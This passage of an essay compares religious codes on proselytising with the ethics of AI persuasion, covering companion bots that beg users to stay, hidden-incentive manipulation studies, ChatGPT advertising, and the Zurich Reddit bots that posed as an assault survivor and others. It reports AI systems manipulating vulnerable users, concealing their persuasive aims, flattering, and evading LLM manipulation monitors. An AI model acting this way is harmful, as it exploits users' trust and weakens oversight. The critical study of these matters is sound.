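| "I exist solely for you" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
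| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, and several other replies angered them, so they stayed to argue. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. Three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave, more than two-fifths had replied politely, and some had reassured Jessie.

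These participants could close the window whenever they liked, but some still stayed for a while out of ordinary politeness. The experiment probably understates the effect on vulnerable users, because its participants were paid adults, with an average age of 42, who had known Jessie for 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept them there, and had doubted that it would after such a short time. A lonely 14-year-old who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may feel a lot of guilt about leaving.

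A goodbye is also easy to protect, because the user has said plainly that they want to leave. The chatbot doesn't need to know whether they are 14, grieving or content. It only has to accept their answer, as the codes expect missionaries to do.

### What the law requires for minors

In October 2025, California passed one of the first laws on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, effective January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users of any age who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the companion is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a suicide procedure and regularly remind users that the companion is not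 human, whatever the user's age.

As passed, the Californian law did not forbid an AI companion to beg a teenager to stay when they said goodbye, even after giving the three-hour reminder. The extra duties also depend on whether the operator knows the user's age, which gives a careless operator a reason not to find out.

In *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, Heesen (2026) calls for careful design for children and other groups who are more easily manipulated. She points out that an artificial friend may say it will be sad if the user switches it off. Regular reminders that the friend is a machine may help a child resist this pressure, but a rule against saying such things would help more.

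### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Studies disagree on whether knowing about the listener makes an AI system more persuasive. If it doesn't, there is less reason to worry about what the system can infer. Much of the concern goes back to a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. GPT-4 with those details had 81.2% higher odds than human opponents of bringing participants closer to its side.

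Salvi and colleagues got that number by comparing personalised GPT-4 with human debaters, so it mixes the effect of knowing the listener with the effect of the persuader being GPT-4 rather than a human. People often misread it, as *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) does when it cites the number as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

Larger studies have found much smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025): putting personal details in the model's instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply for each person. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes the effect as small compared with that of model size, training or rhetorical strategy. *Benchmarking Political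 Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a positive effect for tailored messages, but it was less than a quarter of the estimate for calls to action.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, the chatbot tailored its answers to everyone, and personalisation looked like its most effective strategy. In the fourth, they added a group that received untailored answers and found no significant difference.

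Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 407 people. Participants read about a fictional city's plan for flood barriers and the budget that experts recommended for its risks. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. In some conversations it explained its points using the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and in some it added praise and emojis. The assistant persuaded best without either addition. Each one alone made it less persuasive, and using both gave no advantage. The assistant tailored its points openly, by mentioning the participant's background, so subtler tailoring might have worked better.

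Results differ even within one paper. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people charity appeals that were untailored, tailored to their age, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone else's. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals tailored to someone else did worse. In the second, with 642, correctly tailored appeals did better. Participants were dividing a ten-cent bonus, so neither result is strong evidence about large gifts.

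Together, these studies make it doubtful that knowing a listener's demographic profile adds much to a good argument. But none of the experiments tested whether it helps a persuader to know, for example, that a listener has not slept since her husband's funeral, which is very different from knowing that she is a 52-year-old Republican.

A small experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), came closer. Its 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets with built-in sensors, and each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they had chosen. In two of these, the chatbot received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

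While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensing data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all conversations, they moved towards its position in 53% with sensing and 26% without. After the researchers told them about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no clear sign that their opinions moved less. The order of the sessions might explain part of this, since the disclosure always came in the middle.

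Wei and colleagues' sample of 24 people is very small. They also switched the data and the instruction to adapt on and off together, so either could have made the difference. They did not check whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly, so an operator might gain influence by acting on guesses about people's feelings even when the guesses are wrong.

### When the chatbot has to guess

A missionary can see that a listener is in a hospital bed, but a chatbot usually has to infer vulnerability from what the user types and any stored history. A protective rule requiring it to look for signs of grief, debt or loneliness would also produce a record of which users are easiest to pressure.

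In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) imagines a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her burnout, poor sleep and money troubles after a divorce. Her short-staffed hospital then offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot could use what she has told it to protect her or to find the argument she can't resist.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by giving some protections to everyone. A chatbot doesn't need to know anything about the user to accept a goodbye, avoid inventing deadlines, or leave religion alone until the user raises it. Where the user's situation does matter, it seems best to let the chatbot use signs of vulnerability to reduce pressure, for example by suggesting that the user take more time, but never to choose a more effective argument.

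An outside tester could check this by sending the same question with and without details of a recent death. The chatbot fails if it pushes the grieving user harder or invokes the dead person. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend letting people inspect how a system has adapted to their bodily signals, and offering them a mode that does no sensing at all.

### A widow asks for advice

Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that her husband died three weeks ago and that a small religious community has brought her meals since the funeral. She asks whether to join the community and whether to give it $40,000 from his life insurance. She has mentioned the death herself, so the chatbot doesn't need to infer that she is bereaved.

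Her two questions call for different answers. She can attend a meeting on Sunday and stay at home the next week, so the chatbot can help her find out what the community believes, what it expects of members and what people who left say about it. It should not assume that the group wants her money, since its members may be the kindest people she knows.

The gift is harder to undo, so the chatbot should suggest waiting and explain why. It could ask whether anyone has set a deadline and suggest that she talk to somebody outside the group. The Norwegian bishops' guidance is that asylum seekers should remain welcome without baptism. Similarly, she could ask herself whether the community would still bring meals if she gave nothing.

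Now suppose the community runs the chatbot, which has records of earlier conversations showing that her husband admired the group and that she feels guilty about his last weeks. A message saying that he would have wanted her to give might be true, but it would use her grief to raise money. The one-way rule would bar the chatbot from writing it. If she asked how to donate, the chatbot could still answer, but it should suggest the same delay. An avatar that made the request in her husband's voice would be worse, because she would feel she was refusing him if she said no.

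### When protection becomes paternalism

One objection is that the widow is an adult who may have thought about the community for years. A chatbot insults her if it treats every wish she expresses as a symptom of grief. Anantanand Rambachan made a similar complaint about Hindus who treat converts as children. If she is lonely, repeatedly telling her to wait may also deprive her of company she needs now.

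The Norwegian bishops call asylum seekers very vulnerable, but in the same passage insist that asylum seekers have the same worth and independence as anyone else in the congregation. UDI, Norway's immigration directorate, tells centres that a resident can belong to a vulnerable group without needing special arrangements. When a user is bereaved, a chatbot should likewise take care over its own conduct without assuming that the user can't decide.

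Some rules restrain the persuader, while others restrain the listener. Telling a chatbot not to exploit the widow's guilt doesn't limit her choices, but refusing to tell her how to make the donation does. If she has heard the reasons for waiting and still wants to give the money, the chatbot should help her, just as a bank clerk would after asking whether she was sure. Repeating the warning each time she returns to the subject would also pressure her.

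This distinction doesn't settle the question for children, because protecting them sometimes means limiting what they can do. According to the Bispemøtet guidance, Norwegian law requires that children have a say in decisions about their personal circumstances from the age of seven, gives their views great weight from twelve, and lets them choose their own religion from fifteen. The bishops want unaccompanied minors to wait until they are fifteen to be baptized, and to go through a thorough process first.

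The Oslo Coalition's rule about talking to parents doesn't work well for chatbots. A missionary who knows a family can judge how the parents might react to a daughter's doubts, but a chatbot that alerted them without knowing the family could put her in danger. If it refused to discuss religion, she might turn to a stranger online. When a 15-year-old asks what would happen if she left her parents' faith, it seems better for the chatbot to answer truthfully, avoid urging her either way, and ask whether there is an adult she trusts. It should not tell her parents about the question unless doing so would reduce a serious risk to her safety.

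## When does help become an inducement?

People have been suspicious of religious gifts, such as the meals the community brought the widow, for centuries. William Dampier, a late seventeenth-century English traveller, wrote of French priests in Tonkin, now northern Vietnam, that "alms of rice have converted more than their preaching". Such converts became known as "rice Christians".

Conversion could bring legal help as well as rice. After the Opium Wars, European powers forced treaties on China that gave missionaries special legal privileges. French officials intervened in disputes on behalf of Chinese Catholics, so a man with a quarrel over land had a practical reason to be baptized.

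The phrase insults converts as well as missionaries, because it implies that a poor person's faith can't be sincere. In India, mainly Hindu nationalists now use it as a slur against Christians.

### Why the codes still allow aid

None of the main codes calls for religious groups to withhold aid or to never mention religion to the people they help, although either policy would avoid the suspicion that their aid is an inducement. Withholding aid would leave people hungry, and never mentioning religion would require believers to hide why they came.

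"Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World", issued in 2011 by the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and its partners, bans "allurements" but keeps service as part of Christian witness. It also gives a theological reason not to buy converts, which is that conversion is "ultimately the work of the Holy Spirit". The Oslo Coalition's principle that charity is an end in itself is easier for a secular company to adopt, because it only requires believing that help is worth giving even to someone who never changes their mind.

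The Oslo Coalition was less strict about promises, asking missions only to "be careful" in promising worldly benefits to people who join. A preacher who tells poor families that God makes believers prosper might stay within that rule, although the promise could tempt them more than a bag of rice would.

Aid agencies faced the same problem and wrote their own code in 1994, the *Code of Conduct for the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement*. Its authors were the International Committee of the Red Cross and a sister body, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). Its sponsors included Oxfam, which is secular, and religious bodies such as Caritas, the Lutheran World Federation and the World Council of Churches. Its third article is headed "Aid will not be used to further a particular political or religious standpoint".

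The text under that heading contains a weaker promise. Agencies keep the right to hold religious and political opinions, but they promise not to make aid depend on whether recipients share them. Suppose an agency feeds everyone in a camp and puts a religious leaflet in every bag of rice. It has kept that promise, since nobody has to believe anything to eat, but it has surely used aid to further a religious standpoint.

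Christian agencies still argue about this. World Vision (2019), a large Christian aid organisation, described a "storm of questions" about how it could bear witness to Jesus Christ, as its mission statement requires, while respecting the Red Cross code and its own commitment not to proselytise. According to the IFRC's *Briefing on the Code of Conduct* (2021), the code is "self-policing", and no international association has the authority to punish relief organisations that break it.

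### Bargains, obligations and gratitude

The simplest form of inducement is an open bargain, such as a missionary offering rice for a baptism or a school place for church attendance. All the main codes condemn this, and an investigator can prove it from what people said.

Help carries an implied obligation when nobody states any terms but the recipient has good reason to think they would lose something by refusing. Alan Nichols spent two years in Thailand working with refugees from Burma. In *Ethical Issues in Evangelism and Justice Among the Poor* (1994), he argued that Christians should not press for conversion where people depend completely on foreign support, as they do in refugee camps. He wanted local churches to do the preaching, in partnership with the aid agencies. This separates the person who hands out food from the person who preaches, but it may not reassure a refugee who knows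 that the church and the agency are partners.

Gratitude for help is a different case. A woman whose child recovers in a mission hospital may become curious about the nurses' faith, and they can properly tell her about it when she asks. The Oslo Coalition expressly permits organisations to answer genuine enquiries.

Gratitude and obligation can look the same from outside, and may even feel the same to the person being helped. They differ in what she expects to happen if she says no. Missionaries can't see that expectation, but they can influence it by continuing to help people who have openly declined.

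It also matters whether help is given once or repeatedly. Nichols once gave his coat to a young refugee, and two weeks later found that the man had passed it on to someone who needed it more. After giving the coat away, Nichols could not use it to pressure the man. Food that arrives every week creates more pressure because somebody can stop it, and a chatbot's help is more like the food than the coat.

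### A trial in the Philippines

Evidence about rice Christians is usually anecdote or accusation, but one large experiment has studied preaching to the poor. *Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2018) tested Transform, a programme run by International Care Ministries (ICM), an evangelical anti-poverty organisation founded by Filipino pastors. Transform consisted of 15 weekly 90-minute meetings, split equally between Protestant belief and values, health, and earning a living. Staff also gave out nutritional supplements worth about $5 per family per week, a substantial benefit when the average household in the comparison group earned about $94 a month.

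The researchers had 160 pastors each choose two communities and list the poorest households, which gave them 7,999 households in 320 communities. They randomly assigned the communities to four equal groups. One received the full programme, one only the health and livelihood parts, one only the religious part, and one nothing. Surveyors from a separate research organisation interviewed the households about six months after the programme ended and again after 30 months.

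The main analysis compared everyone whom ICM had invited to the religious lessons with everyone whom it had not:

| Outcome | After six months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of belief and practice | Higher by 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Religious affiliation | Slightly fewer Catholics, but not significantly | 3.6 percentage points fewer Catholics |
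| Household income | 9.2% higher | No significant difference |
| Consumption, food security, hours worked and life satisfaction | No significant differences | No significant differences |
| Perceived economic standing, on a ten-point scale | 0.11 points lower | No significant difference |

The effects on belief were small, and the income result is puzzling because people did not work longer hours or measurably consume more. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the lessons, which taught that everyday work is sacred, may have made people persevere more. The change of affiliation outlasted the increase in religious feeling, which is a reason to be careful with counts of converts, since a mission could report new Protestants who were no more devout than their neighbours.

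The most useful comparison for studying inducement is between preaching with aid and preaching without it. The group that received only the religious lessons got almost no material help. ICM gave its members food only for child malnutrition and estimated fewer than five such cases. J-PAL's *Belief Systems and Poverty Alleviation in the Philippines*, a summary by a network of poverty researchers, lists supplements for this group as well, but the paper's account is more specific and therefore preferable.

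This group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than people who received nothing on a measure of valuing religion for comfort and company. When ICM added the same lessons to the health and livelihood programme, none of the measures of religiosity rose significantly. So the lessons could influence people without material aid, and there is no sign that aid made them more effective. But the researchers could not rule out that the lessons worked equally well with or without aid.

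The trial can't show whether food drew people to the sessions. Households in the two groups with health and livelihood classes attended an average of 8.9 sessions, but ICM did not record attendance in the group with religious lessons alone. The researchers also did not test offering aid on condition of belief, or measure whether anyone felt obliged to listen. Only about 2% of the people surveyed called themselves "not religious at all", so the trial mostly concerns Christians becoming more fervent or changing churches.

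One of its side results is relevant to the Oslo Coalition's rule that staff should make sure any acceptance of their religion is genuine. The surveyors asked people directly whether they had made a personal commitment to Jesus. They also gave people a list of statements that included this one and asked only how many were true, which concealed each person's answer about Jesus. The estimated share who had made a commitment was 26 percentage points lower with the second method. Such estimates are unstable, and the gap was not significantly different among people who had received the religious lessons. Still, if poor people overstate their faith to a neutral surveyor, a missionary who brings food should be even more cautious about believing them.

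The trial also revealed a difficulty with separating aid from preaching. ICM's donors had generally given money expecting it to support programmes with a religious component, so the researchers had to raise separate funds for the version without religion. A strict ban on combining aid with preaching might therefore leave some families with neither. AI companies that give their products away face a similar problem, because someone has to pay for those products.

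### What a chatbot gives its users

A chatbot gives people useful answers, company and praise, usually without asking for anything in return. But its operator may have an aim that the user doesn't know about. The user is then like a patient who doesn't know that missionaries run the hospital.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested such aims in ordinary requests for advice. Their study, known as PUPPET, had 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain. Each chose a question they might realistically ask, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

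In four of the six versions of the experiment, the researchers gave the model a hidden incentive and prompted it to use manipulative tactics. The other two versions had no hidden incentive. The incentive was either harmful, serving the system's owner at the user's expense, or prosocial, serving the user's wellbeing. For instance, if someone asked whether mental health apps really help, a model with a harmful commercial incentive would try to convince them that paid apps work better than free methods. With a lonely user, the harmful incentive was to make the person dependent on the chatbot.

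The odds of participants moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive. This is a better sign of influence than the average change in ratings, which was nearly 16 points in one direction or the other. That average doesn't measure the effect of the hidden incentives, because it includes conversations without one, and people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice.

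The researchers then had GPT-4o examine all the conversations, using instructions from earlier research on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. They compared nine resulting scores with how much each person's belief had changed. Eight had no significant relationship with it, including the scores for whether the model had used manipulative language or any unethical strategy. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, and its correlation was only 0.137, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

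One explanation is that hidden steering can work without any recognisable trick. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which covert incentives alone were nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. DeepMind's policy experiment fits this explanation, since Gemini was about as persuasive there with far fewer manipulative cues. The labels may also be inaccurate, which would hide a real relationship. Two trained people who labelled the tactics in a sample of PUPPET messages agreed exactly only 55% of the time.

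Whichever explanation is right, an inspector who finds no tactics in a chatbot's replies can't conclude that the chatbot had no hidden aim or that its replies had no effect.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a chatbot's developer a reason to favour some answers over others. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by 11 August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the advertisements work for adults on the free service and on Go, a cheap subscription. More expensive subscriptions have no ads.

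ChatGPT's advertising system matches each advertisement to the subject of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to advertisements. Someone asking for recipes may see an offer for grocery delivery. The advertisement is labeled "sponsored" and appears separately from the answer. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on it, but can't read the conversation. OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

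This is much better than a companion that recommends a restaurant without mentioning that the restaurant paid. But it depends on a promise that users can't check. In March, OpenAI reported that the advertisements hadn't affected its measures of consumer trust. The answers could still have been biased, because people would go on trusting a chatbot whose bias they hadn't noticed. An outside tester could put the same shopping questions to accounts with and without advertisements, and count how often each set of answers favoured the advertisers. This test would still miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone.

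Signatories to the Red Cross code say they will try not to depend on a single source of funds, to protect their independence. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, since one with plenty of subscription income can more easily refuse an advertiser who wants a favorable answer.

The arrangement itself also includes an inducement. Free users who turn off advertisements get fewer free messages each day, so OpenAI is offering a benefit in return for attention, as a mission does when it serves soup after the sermon. This seems acceptable for grocery delivery advertisements, because the terms are open and little is at stake. It would be much harder to defend if a church or a political party bought the space, particularly for users who can't afford a subscription. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from sensitive subjects and gives health, mental health and politics as examples, and it should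 add religion to that list.

### Would a stricter rule work?

The Red Cross article suggests a strict rule for AI, under which help must never depend on whether the user accepts the provider's cause or be used to advance that cause.

The first half works well. Suppose a church runs a food bank with a chatbot that helps people fill in forms for state benefits. Testers could pose as three applicants with identical circumstances, one who welcomes an invitation to Sunday's service, one who declines it, and one who mentions belonging to another religion. If the chatbot fills in the form less carefully for any of them, its help depends on the cause. The testers don't have to judge whether the invitation was manipulative, and the PUPPET results suggest that such judgments are a poor guide to influence.

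The second half is too broad if it applies to every chatbot. It would stop a church from offering a Bible tutor, or a political party from offering a chatbot that explains its manifesto, even though people who open these products have chosen to hear about the cause. It might even forbid good service, since satisfied users come back and the operator profits.

Applying the second half makes more sense where people have come for something else. If a woman asks the food bank's chatbot for help with a benefits form, it should finish the form before it mentions the church, and drop the subject if she isn't interested. A general-purpose assistant should follow the strict version throughout, because people who bring it their debts, illnesses and homework aren't asking for the developer's views on politics or religion.

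Some causes are hard to distinguish from good advice. In PUPPET, a prosocial incentive might lead the model to encourage rest over overwork, which many users would welcome. But missionaries also mean well, and if developers could exempt any aim they sincerely thought was good for users, the rule would restrain only cynical developers. A developer that wants its assistant to discourage overwork can tell users that, and they can still ask for help with a 70-hour week.

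### Is sycophancy an inducement?

Praise is a benefit, and lonely people may value it more than a useful answer. Shen and colleagues list flattery as a manipulative tactic. Their example is "You're clearly someone who makes smart decisions", followed by a sales pitch. They did not measure the effect of flattery on its own. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, adding praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive, so we can't assume that flattery reliably persuades people.

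Ordinary sycophancy is mainly a failure of honesty, not an inducement in the religious codes' sense. A chatbot that tells a man his poem is brilliant hasn't asked him to believe anything new, and it would probably praise the next user's poem too.

An AI model's praise comes closer to inducement when the operator gains from it. If a developer finds that people who receive praise return more often, and trains its model to give more of it, the praise becomes a reward for continuing to use the model. The user isn't told this, just as a refugee may not know that a relief agency counts church attendance. The International Religious Liberty Association has a rule against incentives to keep a religion, and sycophancy is similar in that it is most likely to reward people for what they already think. But the rule is about material incentives, so applying it to compliments stretches it considerably.

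The clearest case would be praise that depends on agreement. A political group might sponsor a study assistant that calls a student "thoughtful" when she accepts the group's view on immigration and responds less warmly when she doesn't. Nobody has offered her anything, but after a few weeks she could learn which opinions earn approval. A tester could check for this by submitting two equally good essays with opposite conclusions and comparing the marks and the warmth of the comments. The assistant could still criticise a weak argument in either essay, provided it would make the same criticism if the conclusion were reversed.

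## What must a persuader be honest about?

Under religious codes, missionaries should say who they are, say what they want, and tell the truth, including about other people's beliefs. A missionary can follow one of these rules and break another. For example, a man wearing a church badge may invite a neighbour to a concert without mentioning the sermon at the end, and a preacher who has advertised his sermon may still misdescribe Islam in it.

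### Two travellers in San Francisco

Recruiters for the Unification Church broke the first two rules with David Molko and Tracy Leal, as the Supreme Court of California described in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988). The judges relied mainly on the two recruits' own accounts, which had not yet been tested at trial.

In January 1979, Molko was a 27-year-old law graduate unsure what to do with his life. Two men approached him at a bus stop and invited him to dinner with their "international community" of socially conscious people. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. That evening their friends talked him into taking a van to Boonville, a farm several hours away. They had presented it as a rural getaway, but it was a Church indoctrination centre. Lectures, discussions and group exercise filled his days there, and a member accompanied him wherever he went.

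Molko asked again about religion on his second day and got the same answer. On the twelfth day, a member told him that the group was part of the Unification Church. He also heard that they had hidden this because people who knew negative stories about the Church tended not to listen if they learned its name first. He was angry but stayed. He later gave the Church $6,000 and became a member, and left only after deprogrammers hired by his parents abducted him.

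Leal, a 19-year-old student, was changing buses when recruiters approached her that June. She told them she didn't want to get involved with a religious group. They replied that their members "all came from different religious backgrounds". Their reply may well have been true, but it misled her as effectively as a lie. When she later asked whether they were "Moonies", they assured her they were not. They told her the truth 22 days after meeting her.

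Molko and Leal claimed that the Church believed in "Heavenly Deception", a doctrine that allows lying to people so that they have a chance to hear the teachings of its founder, Sun Myung Moon. The Church denied this. The explanation Molko heard still suggests a test for what a persuader must disclose. The recruiters hid the Church's name because people would have used it to decide whether to come to dinner. If a persuader hides a fact for that reason, the listener needs to know it.

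### Why the judges could rule on concealment

Molko and Leal sued the Church for fraud. The Church conceded, for the sake of argument, that its members had knowingly misrepresented its identity. But both plaintiffs had learned the truth before they formally joined, and the Church argued that this cured the deception. The plaintiffs replied that by then the Church had brainwashed them, so they could no longer refuse to join.

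The lower courts sided with the Church because they thought a jury could not consider the brainwashing claim without judging the Church's teachings. The Supreme Court of California disagreed by six votes to one and allowed the fraud claims to go to trial. It did not decide whether anyone had been brainwashed.

The majority distinguished religious belief, which the American constitution protects absolutely, from religiously motivated conduct, which the state may regulate. A jury can decide whether a recruiter denied having a religious connection without deciding whether Moon was the Messiah, which no court may do. The judges thought that liability for fraud would burden the Church very little, because its members could still worship, raise money and preach in the street. They rejected a proposal to make missionaries obtain informed consent before trying to convert anyone, because a duty to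 hand out specific information would burden religion more than liability for deceiving people.

Leal also claimed that the Church had falsely imprisoned her, because she had come to believe that her family would be damned if she left. The judges rejected this claim because they regarded threats of divine retribution as protected religious speech. The recruiters could therefore frighten her with hell but risked a lawsuit for denying that they were Moonies. This distinction makes more sense if it rests on what a court can check, since the threats seem more distressing than the denial.

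The dissenting judge, Carl Anderson, thought the majority had not really avoided judging religion. He argued that the plaintiffs' conversion, rather than the first lies, caused their injuries, and that nobody could prove brainwashing without questioning the faith itself. He had a point, and Eileen Barker's finding that many recruits soon left the Church by choice makes the brainwashing theory look even weaker.

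A simpler argument, that the recruiters wronged Molko by hiding who they were, would have avoided the problem because it holds even if he could still think perfectly well at the end. He spent twelve days with people he might have avoided if he had known their identity. By the time he learned it, he had made friends there and was more likely to stay. Disclosure therefore has to come before the relationship. A companion chatbot that revealed its political sponsor after three weeks of friendly conversation would be using the recruiters' method.

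### Bots on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Their bots wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and no users noticed. Some of the bots claimed false identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers checked the comments for harmful or unethical content before posting them, as Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, but they evidently approved the false claim to have survived a sexual assault.

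The forum's users can give an award to a comment that changes their mind. A draft paper described in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that the bots were three to six times more persuasive than people by this measure. The number is hard to interpret, because an award shows only that a user chose to give one. The researchers also didn't post similar comments with an AI label, so nobody knows how much the disguise contributed.

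The forum's moderators found out only after the experiment had ended. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they objected that people do not come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". The researchers decided not to publish their results. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots on the forum, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't.

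The moderators' complaint would be valid even if the bots had persuaded nobody. Like Molko, the users spent time with someone they might have avoided, and they never got to choose whether to do so.

The invented identities made this worse. Readers can check an argument about tax policy no matter who makes it, but when a woman describes how the police treated her after an assault, they have to trust that it happened to her. Labeling such a comment as AI-written would have made it unpersuasive, because readers would have known the experience was invented.

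BreakPoint's *What Christians Must Know about AI Persuasion* (2025) reports that one of the subjects was whether Christianity is good for the world. It recommends that Christians cultivate discernment in response to AI deception. That is good advice in general, but it would have been of little use on a forum where users didn't notice the bots.

### Monks who never existed

Anis's *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (2026) reports that millions of people listen to AI-generated personas that look like religious teachers. Dazed's *Can AI gurus answer our most burning spiritual questions?* (2026) describes fake monks and a glamorous Jesus among the digital influencers that profit from people's search for meaning.

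A fake monk may give sound advice, perhaps borrowed from real monks, but the life story behind it is false. People listen to a monk on grief partly because they believe he has spent decades in prayer or meditation and has sat with the dying. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda told Anis that AI might help with information and training, but "can't actually transmit spirituality". If he is right, a fake monk's followers do not get what they came for, even if everything they hear is true. Religious communities therefore have their own reason to insist on disclosure, whether or not a label changes what anyone believes.

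A real guru who offers a chatbot is in a different position, because users can know that it is software and whose teaching it is meant to follow. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that some gurus now offer chatbots, and that a growing number of seekers value AI as a non-judgmental way to reach spiritual insights.

A label in the corner of a video saying that the speaker is an AI may not be enough when the speaker talks about "my years in the monastery". The label and the speech contradict each other, and the speech is more vivid. It would be better to forbid AI personas from claiming experiences that nobody had.

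### Does a label make people harder to persuade?

Supporters of AI labels hope that they will also make people think more critically. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

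The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference, even though nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Older participants, however, reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

Earlier research sometimes found that people respond less favorably to messages they attribute to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. Both results can be right, because people's opinion of a message is a poor guide to whether it persuaded them. Someone may call an argument weak and still be slightly more convinced after reading it.

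All these participants read fixed messages, whereas a chatbot can answer objections. Until recently, nobody had compared different kinds of disclosure in a live conversation. DeepMind's experiment with Gemini couldn't do so because the model kept its goal hidden throughout. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) made the comparison in late July 2026, days before EU rules began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

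In one study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no disclosure, and another third saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

Without disclosure, the chatbot moved people 12.6 points towards its position. With the AI label, it moved them 13.1 points, and the researchers could rule out all but a small effect of the label. When people also saw the instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

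The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. At least 98% in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. They didn't know what the chatbot had been set up to do. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that users form their own ideas about whose interests an AI system serves, and that persuasion trials seldom measure these ideas. Disclosing the chatbot's aim would tell users what they otherwise have to guess.

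Honesty hurt the campaign, because people who saw the instructions found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. But the experiment probably exaggerates how much honesty would hurt an honest campaign, because the instructions revealed a plan to deceive as well as an aim. An honest campaign's chatbot would have no such plan to reveal. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for the conclusion Molko's recruiters reached, that it is better to say nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could measure only the combined effect of revealing the aim and the deception, so we don't know how people would react to a plain statement such as "This chatbot will try to win your support for the policy".

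### Warnings that work and warnings that don't

A vaguer warning may be just as effective. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI model, some participants read that people can instruct these models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%. They didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

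In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no significant difference, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

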